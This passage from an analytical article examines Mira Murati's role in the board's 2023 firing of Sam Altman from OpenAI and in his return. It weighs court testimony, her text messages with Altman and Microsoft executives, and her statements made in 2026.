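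Reports differ on the document's length. Field gives 52 pages, the figure used in court, while Farrow and Marantz describe about seventy. They refer to "memos" and say one was about Altman. The directors were also discussing whether Brockman was fit for his job, so the larger figure may cover more than one document. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

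Toner's testimony is the best evidence of how much Murati's concerns mattered to the board. According to Field, Toner said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, and she called Murati's conversations with the directors "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". But she also said the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Farrow and Marantz likewise write that Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of what they already believed.

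Toner had an interest in showing that the board fired Altman over more than the outside directors' own quarrels with him. Still, the screenshots existed, and Murati has never denied talking to directors. Her statement that she was not "responsible" for the firing is therefore fair if she meant that she didn't vote for it or ask for it, but misleading if readers take it to mean that her information made little difference.

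### Three days as interim chief executive

The directors dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive in the same document. In the passage Reece quotes, Hagey writes that they had "banked on" her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent successor. They also felt unable to reveal that she was one of their main sources, so employees saw the board put a respected executive in charge without learning that her evidence had contributed to Altman's firing.

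Murati did not tell them either. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own conversations with the directors. She described Murati's behaviour after the firing as "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". Fortune (2023) reported that on the Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" and blamed a breakdown in communication.

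Field reports that, according to Toner, Murati told the board she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that. Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati wanted the directors to justify the firing before she supported it, while they were relying on her standing with the staff to make it acceptable.

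It is unclear how much the directors told Murati. thezvi, summarizing Hagey, writes that they asked her to take over without explaining why they had fired Altman. They had given her their reasons by the early hours of Monday 20 November, when she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". When she called their actions "perplexing" four months later, she could have meant that she found the decision unwise, but not that she had never heard the reasons for it.

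That text is one of 78 that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening until Monday morning. The trial made them public, and Field quotes many of them. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare "plan b". Around 2.30 a.m. he asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad". She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad."

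Murati was telling Altman about her talks with the board. People have since turned the exchange into a joke online, and out of context it can look like a verdict on him. Altman asked to join the meeting, and she told him the directors did not want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help. She then told him that the board wanted a new chief executive in place that night, described Shear as "rando twitch guy", and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

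Other messages show her working against the directors who had appointed her. Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that Murati had "rehired" him, and she said yes, though it is unclear what she had formally done. She told Nadella she was not putting her name on what appears to have been the board's Sunday statement defending the firing. Early Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked whether it was real this time, she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition".

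Murati's name came first on the petition, the staff letter threatening a move to Microsoft. The signatories complained, among other things, that the directors had replaced her as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". But Farrow and Marantz write that "even Murati eventually signed", which suggests some hesitation. She could have hesitated and still been listed first, since the names may not follow the order in which people agreed to sign.

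These messages support Murati's claim that she fought the board's actions aggressively, at least from the Sunday on. Toner's word "passive" describes how Murati dealt with the directors, but she was not at all passive with Altman and Microsoft.

She may also have been under pressure. Farrow and Marantz report that while she was interim chief executive, Altman conveyed to her that his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. They cite one anonymous source with knowledge of the conversation, and Altman told them he did not recall it. If it happened, Murati had a personal reason to appear to support him. But they don't say when in those few days the conversation took place, so their account can't show that the warning changed what she did.

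### What she said in 2026

Altman praised Murati after the dispute of March 2024, thanking her on X for "our strong partnership" and for her leadership "during the drama". She left OpenAI about six months later. While she worked for Altman, she had an obvious reason to play down her part in the firing. Her statements since leaving are more useful because that reason no longer applied, although she had new ones as the head of a rival company.

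In April 2026 Murati told Farrow and Marantz, "The board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing." She said everything she had shared was accurate and she stood behind all of it. In both this account and her 2024 note, the directors came to her, which is the disputed point. But her emphasis had shifted from presenting the feedback as nothing new to Altman, and herself as a victim of the old board, to defending the information itself. She added that "we need institutions worthy of the power they wield".

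Jurors in Musk v. Altman heard Murati's deposition the following month, including her testimony that OpenAI had been at risk of falling apart after the firing. Tabios reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict therefore did not cover Murati's remark or who had approached whom.

Murati spoke about the firing again on 4 June, at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. She said that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says that she felt she had to act quickly once she realized the board's decision could be catastrophic for the company. It also reports her as saying that OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not returned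 as chief executive. These claims are close, since she was acting to bring him back, but the article directly quotes her only on what would have happened if she had not acted, not on whether Altman himself was indispensable.

Murati also told the interviewer, Emily Chang, that she regretted not pushing harder for more information, more transparency and a better transition plan, The Next Web reports. When Chang asked whether she still trusted Altman, Murati avoided the question and talked about how few people make the most consequential decisions in AI. She said she worried less about any one leader's character than about the lack of structural checks. Her answer may remind readers of the remark Hao quoted, but she neither repeated nor disowned it.

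### Why she helped to bring Altman back

No published document or testimony shows that Murati ever wanted Altman gone, though the simplest explanation for her actions is that she changed her mind. She gave directors evidence against him in the autumn, accepted his job on 17 November and was campaigning for his return within days. The directors expected her support, but that doesn't show she had agreed to give it. As reporters have quoted her, Toner complained that Murati would not own up to her influence, but did not accuse her of breaking a promise to back the firing.

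Murati more likely had serious doubts about Altman but never asked for his sudden dismissal. This fits her direct complaints to him, in which she asked him to work differently. It also fits her wish for a better transition plan, which is an objection to how the board acted and leaves open whether Altman should have stayed for good. The material she gave Sutskever is harder to explain, because she had little need to give a director allegations about Altman's previous job if she only wanted him to communicate more clearly. She may have hoped that the board would restrain Altman, or she may have thought that his removal was possible and preferred to leave the decision to others.

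Her stated motive, saving the company, is well supported. On the Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement to bring the team together, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had started xAI that year. More than 700 of her colleagues were threatening to leave. Farrow and Marantz report that the investment firm Thrive Capital had suspended a deal that would have let many employees sell shares, and had suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

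Sutskever, who had distrusted Altman enough to vote for his removal, gave the same reason for signing the letter. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien report. Murati's signature is therefore weak evidence against Hao's quotation.
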